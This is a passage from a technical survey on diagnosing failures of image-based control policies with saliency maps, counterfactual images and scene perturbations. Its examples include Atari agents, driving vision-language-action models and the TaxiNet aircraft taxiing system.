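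Some claims were impossible to test as stated. One was that a policy in a submarine game had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, and it's hard to say what evidence would count against that. In a better example, the researchers suspected from the maps that a Ms. Pac-Man policy had memorised its route, so they put an extra pellet right beside it. The policy went past without eating it, as they had predicted.

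Atrey and colleagues sort the changes a researcher can make to a scene into three classes. The classes depend on which concepts the researcher is studying, such as the tunnel a player knocks through the bricks in Breakout.

| Class | Pixels change | State of the game changes | Concept under study changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Yes | No | No | Adding noise to the image |
| Semantics-preserving | Yes | Yes | No | Reflecting a symmetrical scene |
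| Fat-hand | Yes | Yes | Yes | Moving the player somewhere else |

The term "fat-hand" comes from causal modelling, where it describes an intervention that changes more than its intended target. Setting the cart's simulator back to noon would be an example, because it removes the shadow but also brightens everything else. Blurring and masking are mostly distortions. They produce images that the game could never display, so we may learn little about the policy's normal behaviour from its response to them.

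Atrey and colleagues tested an explanation by making a semantics-preserving change, one that shouldn't matter if the explanation was right. They used versions of Atari games whose internal state they could edit. They trained one policy for Breakout and one for Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man.

In Breakout, players can score quickly by knocking a tunnel through the bricks and sending the ball to the top. The maps highlighted a partly finished tunnel, which suggested that the policy had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, a tunnel in a different place should be just as bright on the map. But the tunnel became brighter when the researchers shifted the bricks right and dimmer when they shifted them left. The brightness also changed when they moved the ball and paddle along with the bricks.

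This shows that the map does not highlight tunnels in general. It does not show whether the policy aims at the tunnels it makes in ordinary games, because the test measured the map's brightness, not where the ball went. The results would fit a policy that had learned to hit one part of the wall, or one that the unfamiliar layout disrupted.

In saliency maps for Amidar, the score was often as bright as the player. One explanation was that the policy used the score to track its position in a memorised route. The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways: they reset it to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, fixed it at one number, or counted it down from 3,000. All four changes affected the policy's reward, usually because the player died early. But the score's brightness over time was almost the same as in an ordinary game. For maps made by masking whole objects,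 the correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness was only 0.04 to 0.27, although three of the four values were statistically significant.

The map correctly showed that the displayed score influenced the policy. It did not show which aspect of the score mattered, and it looked nearly the same whether or not the change did serious harm.

The third explanation was that the policy recognised nearby enemies and avoided them. In the blur maps from ordinary play, all five enemies were slightly brighter when they were closer, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, only one of the five showed a significant effect, and it was weak. Something else that varies with distance during play, such as the enemy's place on the board, may have produced the original correlations.

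Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but can't establish them. They tested only two policies and chose the model arbitrarily, so their results don't show how often the maps are misleading. Their survey found that researchers rarely checked the explanations they drew from such maps.

### Masking as an intervention

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, give a partial reply. They argue that masking a region is an experiment on the policy and can give a sound measure of the region's influence, provided that the researcher averages over many masks. They studied a vision-language-action model (VLA), a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. For each frame, they compute an Interventional Significance Score:

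1. Run the policy on the full image and record its action $a^*$.
2. Generate $N$ random masks, each of which keeps every region with probability $p$ and blurs it otherwise.
3. Run the policy on each masked image, and record how far its action $\hat a_k$ is from $a^*$.
4. Score each region by its average over the masks that blurred it.

In symbols, with $m_{ik} = 1$ if mask $k$ keeps region $i$ and 0 if it blurs it,

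$$\text{ISS}_i = \frac{1}{N(1-p)}\sum_{k=1}^{N}(1-m_{ik})\,\lVert \hat a_k - a^*\rVert^2 .$$

The squared distance is a proxy for a more general measure of how much the policy's distribution over actions has changed. The two are proportional if the policy's actions follow a bell curve of fixed width, but not if the policy could sensibly pass an obstacle on either side, since the average of those actions would be to drive straight into it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

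The score is also hard to interpret, because a region that the policy doesn't use still scores above zero. In the cart example, with blanking instead of blurring and $p = 0.5$, the shadow scores 0.625, the sky 0.375 and the line 0.25. The sky has no effect, but other regions are often blank at the same time, so its score includes their effects. The line scores lower than the sky because blanking it partly cancels the effect of blanking the shadow. If the masks keep 90% of regions, the sky drops to about 0.12 and the line stays at 0.25, so the line correctly ranks above the sky.

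From these scores, Zhang and colleagues compute a Nuisance Mass Ratio. They label each part of the image as the robot, as something the task requires (such as a cup or the table under it), or as a nuisance, such as the wall, a reflection or an unrelated object. Then they take the highest-scoring parts $H$, normally the top 10%, and find the fraction of them that lies in the nuisance area $\Omega$:

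$$\text{NMR} = \frac{|H\cap\Omega|}{|H|}.$$

If 9 of the top 20 patches are on the wall, the ratio is 0.45. A high ratio suggests that the policy relies on the background.

The policy was trained on 18 simulated tasks, such as closing a jar, and tested on those and 23 new ones. It succeeded in 59% of trials on the training tasks and 24% on the new ones. Across all 41 tasks, with five random seeds each, the correlation between the ratio and the success rate was −0.77, so the policy tended to do worse on tasks where it responded more to the background.

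The correlation is strong, but it doesn't show that the background caused the failures. The researchers tried five cut-offs and highlighted the one with the strongest correlation. The calculation also mixes familiar and new tasks, which could differ in both the ratio and the success rate for other reasons. And if the scores were random, the ratio would equal the background's share of the image. Tasks with small objects would then have high ratios, and small objects may also be harder to grasp.

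To test whether the scores are faithful to the policy, the researchers altered the texture or shape of nuisance regions, or put patches on them, in 1,000 episodes. They then compared how much the map changed with how much the action changed. The correlations were 0.64 to 0.78 for their score and 0.49 to 0.64 for attention weights. Their score tracks the policy's behaviour better, but it has an advantage in this test because it already measures changes in the action. With 100 masks per frame, a map takes 5.2 seconds to compute, compared with 0.08 seconds for a single action, so the method is suitable only for analysis after the run.

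The Nuisance Mass Ratio also assumes that someone can say in advance which regions are irrelevant. A simulator can label every pixel as wall, table or cup, but a person has to judge whether the wall matters. The shadow of a gripper on a table shows how high the gripper is, and a corner of the room can help a robot work out where its camera points, so a policy that relies on them isn't necessarily at fault. The ratio can also miss a real fault. If a policy identifies a cup by its colour and fails when the cup is blue, the highest scores may all lie on the cup, giving a perfect ratio of 0.

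Blurring random patches is still a distortion in Atrey and colleagues' terms. Zhang and colleagues give a better measure of which regions influence the action, but the main objection still applies because they don't show which concept a region stands for in the policy.

### Pixel sets with a guarantee

Random masks test only a sample of the possible changes to an image. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, use a program that can prove facts about a neural network to cover all changes up to a certain size. They look for a set of pixels $A$ such that, if those pixels stay fixed and every other pixel changes by at most $\epsilon$, the output changes by at most $\delta$:

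$$
\begin{aligned}
&x'_i = x_i \ \text{ for } i \in A, \quad |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon \ \text{ for } i \notin A \\
&\Longrightarrow\ |F(x') - F(x)| \le \delta .
\end{aligned}
$$

The method goes through the pixels one at a time. For each pixel, it uses the proving program to check whether the output could change by more than $\delta$ when that pixel and all those already found irrelevant are allowed to vary. If so, the method adds the pixel to the explanation, and the program provides an altered image as evidence. Otherwise, it marks the pixel as irrelevant. In a worked example with nine pixels, the method finds pixels 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 9 irrelevant, so the explanation is pixels 4, 5 and 8. Removing any of these three would break the guarantee.

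Wu and colleagues applied this to a network that estimates an aircraft's sideways position on a taxiway from a 27-by-54-pixel greyscale image. With $\epsilon$ at 5% of the brightness range, the explanations contained the centre line and the more distant line at the taxiway's edge, as one would hope. In some images they also contained an area at the bottom middle with no line. The researchers interpret this to mean that the network relies on the absence of the centre line there as well as on its presence elsewhere.

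In the six images shown, the network's estimates were off by only 2 to 20 cm, so the explanations are for nearly correct outputs. The method works the same way on wrong outputs. The paper suggests that the 5% allowance covers modest changes in brightness, such as those from weather. But the guarantee requires the pixels in the explanation to stay unchanged, and a cloud would darken those pixels too.

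The explanation depends heavily on the choice of $\epsilon$. For the cart, suppose the contrasts can vary by 0.2 and the steering by 0.1 m. The method then proves the shadow irrelevant, because its pull stays at 1 m for any contrast from 0.6 to 1. Yet deleting the shadow would reverse the steering. If the contrasts can vary by 0.5, the shadow becomes part of the explanation. The guarantee holds in both cases, but a small $\epsilon$ does not cover the change that the engineer cares about.

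The order in which the method visits the pixels also affects the explanation. For handwritten digits, explanations averaged 181 pixels when the method visited the least influential pixels first and 294 when the order was random. Computing time is a more serious limit. With $\epsilon$ at 3%, explaining one taxiing image took about 2 minutes for a small network and nearly 2.5 hours for a convolutional one. Faster proving programs can handle larger networks, but their explanations include more pixels than necessary. Even so, all the networks in these experiments are far smaller than a VLA.

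### What a region's score leaves open

A saliency map is most useful when the policy relies on a region that clearly should not matter. If an engineer blanks out a roadside billboard and the steering changes, something is wrong, whatever the billboard shows. Greydanus and colleagues planted such a cue in their game frames, and their maps highlighted it.

A bright region over the cart's shadow does not show whether the network is responding to the shadow's darkness or to its sharp edge, because blurring or blanking the region changes both. To separate them, the engineer could render an equally dark shadow with soft edges and run the policy again. The map also does not identify the underlying fault. A network that was trained without shadows, one that follows the sharpest edge, and one whose small error is exaggerated by the steering formula can all produce a map that highlights the shadow.

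Objects that the policy fails to respond to are even harder to identify from a saliency map. If the policy doesn't detect a pedestrian, masking the pedestrian doesn't change its output, so the pedestrian's score is 0, the same as for a patch of sky. The map helps only someone who already knows that the pedestrian should matter, as the researchers did with the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man.

Some methods cannot show that a failure was caused by something absent from the image, such as a worn-away stretch of line. Blurring a uniform patch of asphalt doesn't change it, so the patch scores 0 for any policy. Integrated gradients with a black baseline always gives a black pixel a score of 0, because the pixel is the same in the baseline and the image. The gradient and VeriX can highlight an empty area, since both depend on how the output would change if the area became brighter. But the gradient describes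 only tiny changes, and VeriX covers changes only up to $\epsilon$, which was 5% in the taxiing example. Restoring a missing line would change the pixels by much more. To test whether the missing line caused the failure, the engineer has to paint it back in and run the policy again.

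## Can a generated image show what would have prevented the failure?

A saliency map can highlight a traffic light without showing whether the policy responded to its colour or just its presence. A counterfactual image changes what is in the region, for example by turning the light from red to green. If the policy then drives on, the colour mattered. In *STEEX*, Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues use this case to argue that an explanation should cover a region's content as well as its location.

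### The search for the nearest better image

Let $x_0$ be the failing image and $a'$ the action that the engineer would have preferred. The simplest search looks for the image $x$ that solves

$$\min_x\; L\big(\pi(x),\,a'\big) + \lambda\, D(x, x_0).$$

The loss $L$ is small when the policy's output is close to $a'$. $D$ measures how much the image has changed, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily the search penalizes that change. If $\lambda$ is too low, the result may be a different scene. If it is too high, the search returns nearly the original image, and the policy still chooses the old action. Researchers therefore run the policy on the finished image and report how often the action changed as intended, a rate called validity.

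This formula doesn't require the image to look real. Suppose the delivery cart's image has 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, and turning any one pixel from black to white moves the cart 1 mm, left for some pixels and right for others. Deleting the shadow brightens 625 pixels by 0.8 each and moves the cart 0.5 m to the left. The cart moves just as far left if a speckle pattern changes every pixel by only 0.05, brightening those that push the cart left and darkening those that push it right. The sum of squared changes is 400 for deleting the shadow and 25 for the speckle, so the search will choose the speckle. It is nearly invisible, and the engineer can learn nothing about shadows from it.

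Such a pattern is called an adversarial example. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent. They differ in whether the change means anything to a person.

The usual remedy is to search only among images that a generator can produce. A generator $G$ is a network trained to turn a short list of numbers, the latent code $z$, into a realistic image. If $z_0$ is the code that reproduces the failing image, the problem becomes

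$$\min_z\; L\big(\pi(G(z)),\,a'\big) + \lambda\, D(z, z_0).$$

A good generator has no code that produces the speckle, but it may have one that produces a paler shadow. The realism of the images therefore depends on the generator. Yeh, Sequeira and colleagues (2022), in *Outcome-Guided Counterfactuals for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, warn that some codes still produce implausible scenes. They add a step to move the code towards images that stay nearly the same when the network encodes and redraws them.

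### Redrawing game frames

Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, built such a search for policies that play Atari games:

1. Split the policy before its last layer. The earlier layers turn a frame into 256 numbers, and the last layer turns those into a probability for each action.
2. Train an encoder to compress the frame into 16 numbers, while another network tries to predict the action probabilities from them. The encoder learns to defeat that network, so its numbers keep the scene but lose whatever decides the action.
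3. Train a generator to redraw the frame from the 16 numbers and the action probabilities together.
4. For the frame to be explained, find the smallest change to the policy's internal numbers that makes $a'$ likely. Give the resulting probabilities to the generator, which draws the counterfactual.

The search in step 4 uses a smoother re-encoding of the internal numbers, because small changes to the original numbers can produce unrealistic images. No step runs the policy on the finished image.

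Thirty people rated how real Space Invaders images looked, from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real frames averaged 4.97, the counterfactual images 4.00, and images from a stripped-down version of the method 1.93.

Their main experiment tested whether people could recognise a flawed policy. They trained one policy normally and another with its own ship masked out of the image. The two scored about equally, and people could not reliably tell them apart by watching. Sixty people who were not machine learning experts watched a video of each policy, guessed which was faulty, and said which of four kinds of object it was blind to. The participants then studied 10 explained frames from each policy and answered again. Half saw generated counterfactuals, and the other half saw the most similar real frame, out of 25 million, in which the policy had acted differently.

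| Explanation | Chose the flawed policy before | Chose it after | Named the flaw after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated image | 57% | 90% | 60% |
| Most similar real frame | 63% | 47% | 17% |

Nobody had named the flaw beforehand, and random guessing would have named it 12.5% of the time. The real frames looked perfect but often differed from the original in many ways, which confused people. The drop from 63% to 47% was not statistically significant.

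The generated images worked because the ship did not move in any counterfactual for the blind policy. The task was fairly easy, though, since participants knew that one policy had a faulty sensor, and they had only four objects to choose from. Olson and colleagues also raised a generator setting for the flawed policy to make its changes more visible, so some of the difference between the two sets of images may have come from that setting rather than the flaw.

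### Translation from one action to another

*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) treats the task as image translation, like turning a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra. It groups frames by the action the policy chooses, then trains one generator to translate a frame from any group to any other. The generator is trained to produce frames that a second network, the discriminator, classifies as real and as belonging to the target action. It is also trained to recover the original frame when translating the result back, which discourages unnecessary changes.

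When Huber and colleagues ran the policies on the finished images, the action changed as intended in 46% to 70% of cases, compared with 17% to 28% for the method of Olson and colleagues. For one Pac-Man policy, this share fell from 59% to 45% when they left duplicate frames in the training data and let common actions dominate it. The check is imperfect because these policies take four successive frames, and Huber and colleagues gave them four copies of the edited one, which removes all motion.

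Their tests included both Space Invaders policies from the earlier study. On these policies, Olson and colleagues' images produced the intended action only 17% or 18% of the time. So people had found the flaw even though most of the images they used probably did not change the action as labelled. The images still showed which object the policy ignored, but a good result in a user study evidently doesn't prove that the counterfactuals are valid.

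Huber and colleagues gave people a harder task, using three Pac-Man policies trained with different rewards. One mainly pursued blue ghosts, one collected power pills and one avoided ghosts. Participants saw five frames from each policy and chose up to two objects that mattered most to it, earning one point for each policy they got right. The average score out of 3 was 0.80 for the 30 people who saw no counterfactuals, 1.18 for the 28 who saw counterfactuals from the older method, and 1.65 for the 23 who saw counterfactuals from the new one. The new method's improvement over both other groups was statistically significant. Each group started with 30 people, but the researchers removed those who gave nonsensical answers, hurried, or never opened a counterfactual. The last rule could only remove people from the two groups that had counterfactuals, which may have left more diligent people in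 those groups.

Participants also had to say which of two policies would score more points and which would survive longer. Counterfactuals made no significant difference to their answers. Someone who knows that a policy chases blue ghosts still has to know the game well enough to judge whether that helps. The pictures didn't make people more satisfied either, and some complained of visual artefacts.

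### Editing driving scenes

Street scenes contain many objects, and changing any of several may reverse a decision. STEEX, a method by Jacob and colleagues, limits the possibilities by keeping every outline fixed. It divides the photograph into kinds of region, such as road, car and tree, and gives each kind its own appearance code. It then searches for an image that reverses the decision, changing only these codes. The user can restrict the search to certain kinds of region, such as traffic lights, to see what change to the lights alone would reverse the decision.

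STEEX keeps the outlines fixed, so it can turn a light green but can't move a car. *OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) removes this limit with a generator that builds a scene from 40 blobs, which typically come to represent separate objects. Each blob has a centre, size, proportions, angle and a code for its appearance, and it disappears from the scene if its size falls to zero. The search can therefore move, recolour, add or remove objects. The distance term adds up the absolute changes across all blobs, which favours large changes to a few of them over small changes to many.

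In one example, a classifier predicted that a car could go left. OCTET reversed the prediction by moving the parked cars on the left closer. When the researchers let it change only one yellow car, it moved that car to the left, and when they let it change only the road, it added a double line. Zemni and colleagues report in their conference slides that such images helped people in a user study anticipate a model's failures and find its biases.

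Samadi, Shirian and colleagues (2023), in *SAFE*, object that a region chosen by the user may not be the one where the smallest change would suffice. They compute a saliency map $s$ with Grad-CAM, the gradient-based method that passed the randomisation tests, and give it to the generator. They then penalise changes outside the bright regions:

$$L_{\text{fuse}} = \lVert (x - x') \odot (1 - s)\rVert_1 ,$$

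where $x'$ is the edited image. Validity was 94%, against 55% for a similar generator without the map.

In one of the edited images from Samadi and colleagues, a pedestrian and a yellow vehicle fade out and a street sign becomes a green traffic light. They take the location of such changes as a sign that the classifier had learned to focus on relevant features. But the penalty pushes changes into the bright regions of the map, so their location adds little to what the map already showed. If the map misses the trigger, the penalty makes the generator less likely to change it.

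Samadi and colleagues list validity rates of 97% for STEEX and 96% for OCTET, far above those for the Atari policies, but the tasks aren't comparable. All three driving methods explain networks that take a single photograph and give a yes-or-no answer about an action, without steering a car. Each generated image therefore has only one other answer to reach.

### Diffusion and instruction-based editors

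Many current methods, including those in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* and *Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Compositional Generative Models*, use diffusion models, which produce an image by starting from noise and removing it in steps. The second paper warns that edits to whole images often mix several changes, making it unclear which one mattered. Its method keeps a separate code for each object and adjusts those codes while steering the noise removal towards the target label.

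Other editors make a change that the engineer has already chosen, without using the policy to select it. The engineer types "remove the shadow" or outlines the shadow, and the editor fills in plausible asphalt. This is less helpful when the engineer has no idea what went wrong, but it tests a suspected cause more directly than a search that might change something else.

### Images on which perception is unreliable

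Sometimes the first sign of trouble is that the perception network has low confidence in a camera image. Pohland and Tomlin (2025), in *Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals*, turn such an image into a similar one on which the network would be reliable. They measure reliability with a competency score, which is the probability of the network's top label multiplied by the estimated probability that the image resembles the training data. They get this estimate from an autoencoder, a network that compresses and then rebuilds images, because it rebuilds unfamiliar ones poorly.

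They used pictures of a simulated lunar surface and of German speed limit signs. For each, they made 600 unreliable images with six known causes: an unfamiliar object, noise, pixelation, or a wrong level of brightness, contrast or saturation.

Two of the five methods adjust pixels directly. On the signs, they raised the score above the threshold for 96% and 98% of images, but the changes were often invisible or looked like odd artefacts. The signs' distance from real images, on a standard measure, rose from 30 to more than 80. This is the speckle problem again, even though one method's distance term was designed to match human judgements of similarity.

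The other three methods produce their images through the autoencoder. One rebuilds the image, one searches for a better code nearby, and one takes the closest code from a set of familiar images. The results looked far more realistic and usually corrected the real cause of the failure. Astronauts disappeared from the lunar scenes, overexposed images darkened, and a 20 km/h sign, which was missing from the training data, changed to a familiar speed limit.

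Engineers should still interpret these pictures carefully. The method that only rebuilds the image doesn't use the classifier, so it shows what the autoencoder can't reproduce, which may not be what lowered the classifier's confidence.

Pohland and Tomlin then had a language model, LLaMA 3.2, name the cause of each problem. It was right for about 19% of images when given only the original, and for 29% to 37% when also given a counterfactual. Most of the gain came from noisy images, where accuracy rose from 10% or less to between 64% and 82%. Accuracy never exceeded 21% for brightness, contrast or saturation, and it fell for pixelation. After they fine-tuned the model, it was right more than 95% of the time with or without the counterfactual. They didn't test whether the counterfactual images help people.

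### Removing the object that a driving model names

Some driving VLAs write a reason before they plan a movement, for example that a pedestrian is crossing and the car should slow down. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, test such reasons by erasing the named object:

1. Take the object from the model's written reason, keeping only cases with a single object that an editor could remove.
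2. Outline it in every camera view and every frame, and correct the outlines by hand.
3. Erase it with a diffusion-based editor.
4. Run the model again, so that it writes a new reason and plans a new trajectory.

The researchers chose the editor by having five people rate the output of three candidates. The winner averaged 4.61 out of 5, against 3.65 and 3.40 for the others. It also removes an object's shadow and reflections, which would otherwise show that something was there. They threw out cases with leftover clues, such as the red glow of an erased car's tail lights. This left 104 to 164 objects for each of three models.

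The new reasons did not mention the erased objects, so the text did depend on the images. But the new trajectory did not always match the new text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's original explanation was that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, the explanation changed to nudging left because of another vehicle, but the planned path hardly changed. Manalu and colleagues found such mismatches by inspecting the outputs and don't report how often they occurred.

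Their other tests help to explain the mismatches. They left the images alone, rewrote the model's stated reason so that it called for a different action, and compared the effect on the trajectory with that of blanking the cameras. Alpamayo-1.5 was the most sensitive of the four models they tested this way, and rewriting its reason had at most 19% of the effect of blanking. Two others, AutoVLA and ORION, responded more when the text was missing or meaningless than when it called for the wrong action.

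They also checked whether each model's path ended on the side that matched its stated direction. AutoVLA's path did in 187 of 202 cases on one dataset, but Alpamayo-1.5's did in only 71 of 155. This check may count some correct small movements as mismatches, because a car that nudges left on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right.

If the trajectory stays the same after an object is erased, that also doesn't prove the object had no influence. The researchers left the record of the car's recent motion unchanged. If the car had already begun to brake for a pedestrian, that record would still contain the braking after the pedestrian was erased, and the model could continue braking.

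*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes a related test that changes either a pedestrian or the lighting in real frames, then records which way the plan changes. A sound policy should account for the pedestrian and ignore harmless lighting changes.

### Several changes at once

A search for the smallest edit may change more than one thing, or something other than what the engineer suspects. In the four-region example for the delivery cart, the shadow's contrast was 0.8 and the line's was 0.5. The cart moved sideways by $\min(1, 2x_{\text{shadow}}) - x_{\text{line}}$, or 0.5 m to the right. Each edit in this table makes the cart go straight.

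| Edit | Shadow contrast | Line contrast | Sum of squared changes | Sum of absolute changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fade the shadow | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.303 | 0.55 |
| Strengthen the line | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.242 | 0.66 |

The nearest counterfactual alters both features if the distance term squares the changes, but only the line if it adds up absolute changes, as OCTET's does. Fading the shadow alone would also prevent the failure, but it is not the nearest counterfactual under either distance term. A search that follows the gradient would also miss the shadow, as the gradient map did.

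Each of these images correctly shows a change that would have altered the action, but an engineer who sees only one may take it for the whole explanation. When an edit changes several features, the engineer also can't tell which change altered the action, as with a fat-hand intervention.

One response is to undo the changes separately. For the image from Samadi and colleagues with the altered pedestrian, vehicle and sign, six more images would cover every partial combination. Another response is to edit only one object from the start, as STEEX and OCTET allow. The engineer then learns whether changing that object is enough to change the decision. The engineer still needs to check how drastic the change was, because a generator with enough freedom can often reverse a decision using an object that played no part in the failure. If it turns a distant billboard into a stop sign and the car brakes,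 that hardly shows that the billboard caused the failure.

### Triggers that the generator can't produce

Generated images can get details wrong. In Olson and colleagues' images, small objects such as shots sometimes disappeared, and one frame from a submarine game showed two submarines, which never happens in the game. They note that losing small objects could matter more in a game like Pong, where the ball is tiny.

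A generator is especially likely to misdraw a scene found by falsification, because falsifiers often find unusual scenes and generators draw best what was common in their training data. For example, a generator trained on midday images may be unable to draw a long evening shadow. If that shadow triggered the failure, the code $z_0$ would describe the scene without it, and the search would give the wrong reason for the policy's action.

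In OCTET, Zemni and colleagues require the classifier to make the same decision on the reconstructed image as on the original before they edit anything. They also train the reconstruction to preserve the classifier's internal features. An engineer can make a similar check by running the policy on the unedited reconstruction. If the policy no longer takes the action that caused the failure, something the generator lost was responsible for that action. Comparing the two images may show what was lost, and pasting the missing details back one at a time would confirm which one mattered.

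If the action stays the same, the reason may be that the generator can't make the relevant change. STEEX can't show that a car was too close, because it can't move the car. When a search with STEEX fails, or succeeds only with a bizarre edit, the engineer should try an editor that can make different changes before ruling out any cause.

### From one frame to a whole run

All the searches described so far change the controller's output for one image, but a controller fails over a run. Suppose the shadow stays in view for six frames and pushes the cart 0.5 m to the right in each, so the cart ends 3 m from its line. An edited image that makes the cart go straight in one frame still leaves it 2.5 m away, beyond the 2 m limit. A counterfactual for the last frame would look just as convincing as one for the first, even though the cart had already passed the limit by then.

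Searching for a change in a quantity closer to the final outcome helps a little. Yeh and colleagues let the user ask for a change in the policy's value estimate or in other measures of its behaviour. In the strategy game StarCraft II, for example, the search raised the value estimate by adding another target for the player to capture. The result is still a prediction from one scene, made here by a network trained to imitate the policy's estimates. Both the policy's estimates and the imitation can be wrong.

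Rerunning the edited scene gives a stronger answer. If the image search fades the shadow, the engineer deletes the shadow in the simulator and starts the run again. This takes little extra work because falsification has already supplied the simulator and the starting state. Yaacov and colleagues search for counterfactual scenes by moving obstacles in the simulator, without generating images.

Some image edits have no matching control in the simulator. There may be no setting for a worn line or a dirty lens. In that case the engineer can place the editor between the simulated camera and the policy, so that the action becomes

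$$u_t = \pi\big(E(I_t)\big),$$

where $E$ applies the same edit to every frame, such as "remove the shadow". The physics then responds to each new action, and the run ends in success or failure. Huber and colleagues' generator takes about 0.01 seconds per image, so 200 frames would take about 2 seconds. Slower diffusion editors would also work, because a simulator can wait. The main difficulty is consistency. If the editor leaves a trace of the shadow in some frames, or draws the asphalt differently each time, the policy may respond to the flicker.

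*Beyond the Leaderboard* mentions systems for recorded drives that have no simulator. They reconstruct the real scene, then insert or redraw other road users as the run proceeds. This allows a closed-loop test of removing a pedestrian, as long as the reconstruction looks right from positions the original car never reached.

### Which faults an edited image can diagnose

The evidence for generated images is strongest when a policy ignores something it needs, as the blind policy did in Olson and colleagues' study. This kind of fault is hard to see in a saliency map. The engineer should confirm the fault by moving or removing the object directly, since a weak generator might leave an object unchanged only because it can't redraw it.

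Edited images can also reveal a missing feature, as when a search repaints a worn stretch of line. They can also show which property of an object matters. If softening the shadow's edge makes the cart go straight, the network probably follows sharp edges. If only the darkness matters, a gap in the training data becomes more plausible. Removing the whole shadow can't distinguish these faults, so the engineer has to request the narrower edits.

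Pohland and Tomlin's competency images point towards gaps in the training data, because the competency score falls when an image is unlike that data. Their experiments with planted causes support this use, but only for classifiers.

A generated image doesn't show whether the fault lies outside the network. If the cart's steering formula overreacts, removing the shadow from the image still prevents the failure, so the engineer needs the substitution test to find that fault.

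## What happens when one feature of the scene is changed?

Engineers can usually change the scene in the simulator where falsification found the failure. They can delete the shadow, leave everything else in place and let the controller drive again. This change, called a semantic perturbation, shows whether the whole run still fails, while editing an image shows only whether one action changes.

### The experiment

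Let $\rho(d)$ be the robustness value of a run in scene $d$ from a fixed starting state. If $d'$ is the same scene with one feature changed, the effect of the change is

$$\Delta = \rho(d') - \rho(d).$$

The engineer reruns the failing scene unchanged to confirm the failure, then changes one scene parameter and runs the controller to the end from the same start, with the same random seed. Before changing the next parameter, the engineer restores the last one. For the delivery cart that failed at 17:00, the results might look like this:

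| Change to the 17:00 scene | Robustness value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.3 | |
| Remove the parked bicycle | −0.3 | 0 |
| Set the clock to noon | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Turn off shadows only | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Make the orange light white, keep the shadows | −0.2 | 0.1 |

Setting the clock to noon prevents the failure, but it changes both the shadows and the colour of the light. The last two rows separate these two changes, and the shadows account for most of the effect.

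Some controllers behave slightly differently even when nothing meaningful has changed, so the engineer should measure that variation first. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, removed one road user at a time from more than 80,000 simulated driving scenes and recorded how a planning network's speed and path changed. Changing only the order in which the network received the objects moved the planned speed by up to 2.0 m/s and the path by up to 1.5 m in 99% of cases, so they counted an object as relevant only if removing it had a larger effect than that.

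When checked against these results, none of the three ways of combining attention weights found all the relevant objects. A threshold low enough to catch most of them also flagged many irrelevant ones. But these results cover the plan for a single frame, not the outcome of a whole run.

The rerun may also fail in a different way, as Elimelech and colleagues found, so a pass-or-fail verdict isn't enough. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) describes a method that varies a failing driving scene and sorts the reruns into those that don't fail, those that fail differently, and those that fail for the same reason as the original. The method separates the two kinds of failure by comparing the records of the runs.

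### Diagnosing an aircraft taxiing system

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) carried out both the falsification and the repair of TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a runway. Like the taxiing system that Chakraborty and Bansal studied, it has a network that estimates the aircraft's position from images taken by a camera on the right wing, and a separate controller that steers. The Berkeley researchers had to find TaxiNet's weaknesses without knowing which images Boeing had used for training.

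Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centre line. For the many tests that started further away, the researchers required it to come within 1.5 m in the first 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. They varied six scene parameters in a flight simulator: the aircraft's position along and across the runway, its heading, the type of cloud, the amount of rain, and the time of day between 6:00 and 18:00. In about 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet met the requirement in 55.2% and left the runway in 9.1%.

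They then plotted the robustness value against each parameter, and three problems stood out:

- **Early morning.** TaxiNet did well in the late morning but consistently failed soon after dawn, when the light was dim.
- **One stretch of runway.** Between about 1,350 and 1,500 m, the aircraft veered off. The airport map showed another runway crossing there, and in the camera images the crossing hid both the centre line and the edge markings.
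- **Clear afternoons.** At 8:00, TaxiNet did much worse under dark clouds than under a clear sky. At 14:00 it was the other way round.

The afternoon failures were puzzling because the images were bright and clear, and TaxiNet did very well at noon, the brightest time. The researchers compared images from different hours and noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. Clouds made the shadow much fainter.

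To test whether the shadow was responsible, the researchers fixed the aircraft's starting position, cleared the sky and varied only the time of day. They ran this series once with shadows and once with the simulator's shadow rendering switched off. Performance fluctuated strongly through the afternoon in the first run, and the fluctuations disappeared in the second.

This is much better evidence than the plots, because the switch changes only the shadows, while the time of day also changes the scene's brightness and colour. It doesn't show whether the network responded to the shadow's edge or its darkness. The researchers ran no such test for the other two problems, though they could have brightened the early morning scenes without moving the sun, or repainted the markings across the intersection.

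Finally, they reran the failures with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates, and every run met the specification. They concluded that the network's errors caused all the failures. As with the cart, though, a more tolerant controller might also have prevented some of them.

### What retraining fixed

The researchers trained new networks on the same number of images as the original, using different ways of choosing the scenes.

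| Training scenes | Met the specification | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread over the parameters | 83% | 0.6% |
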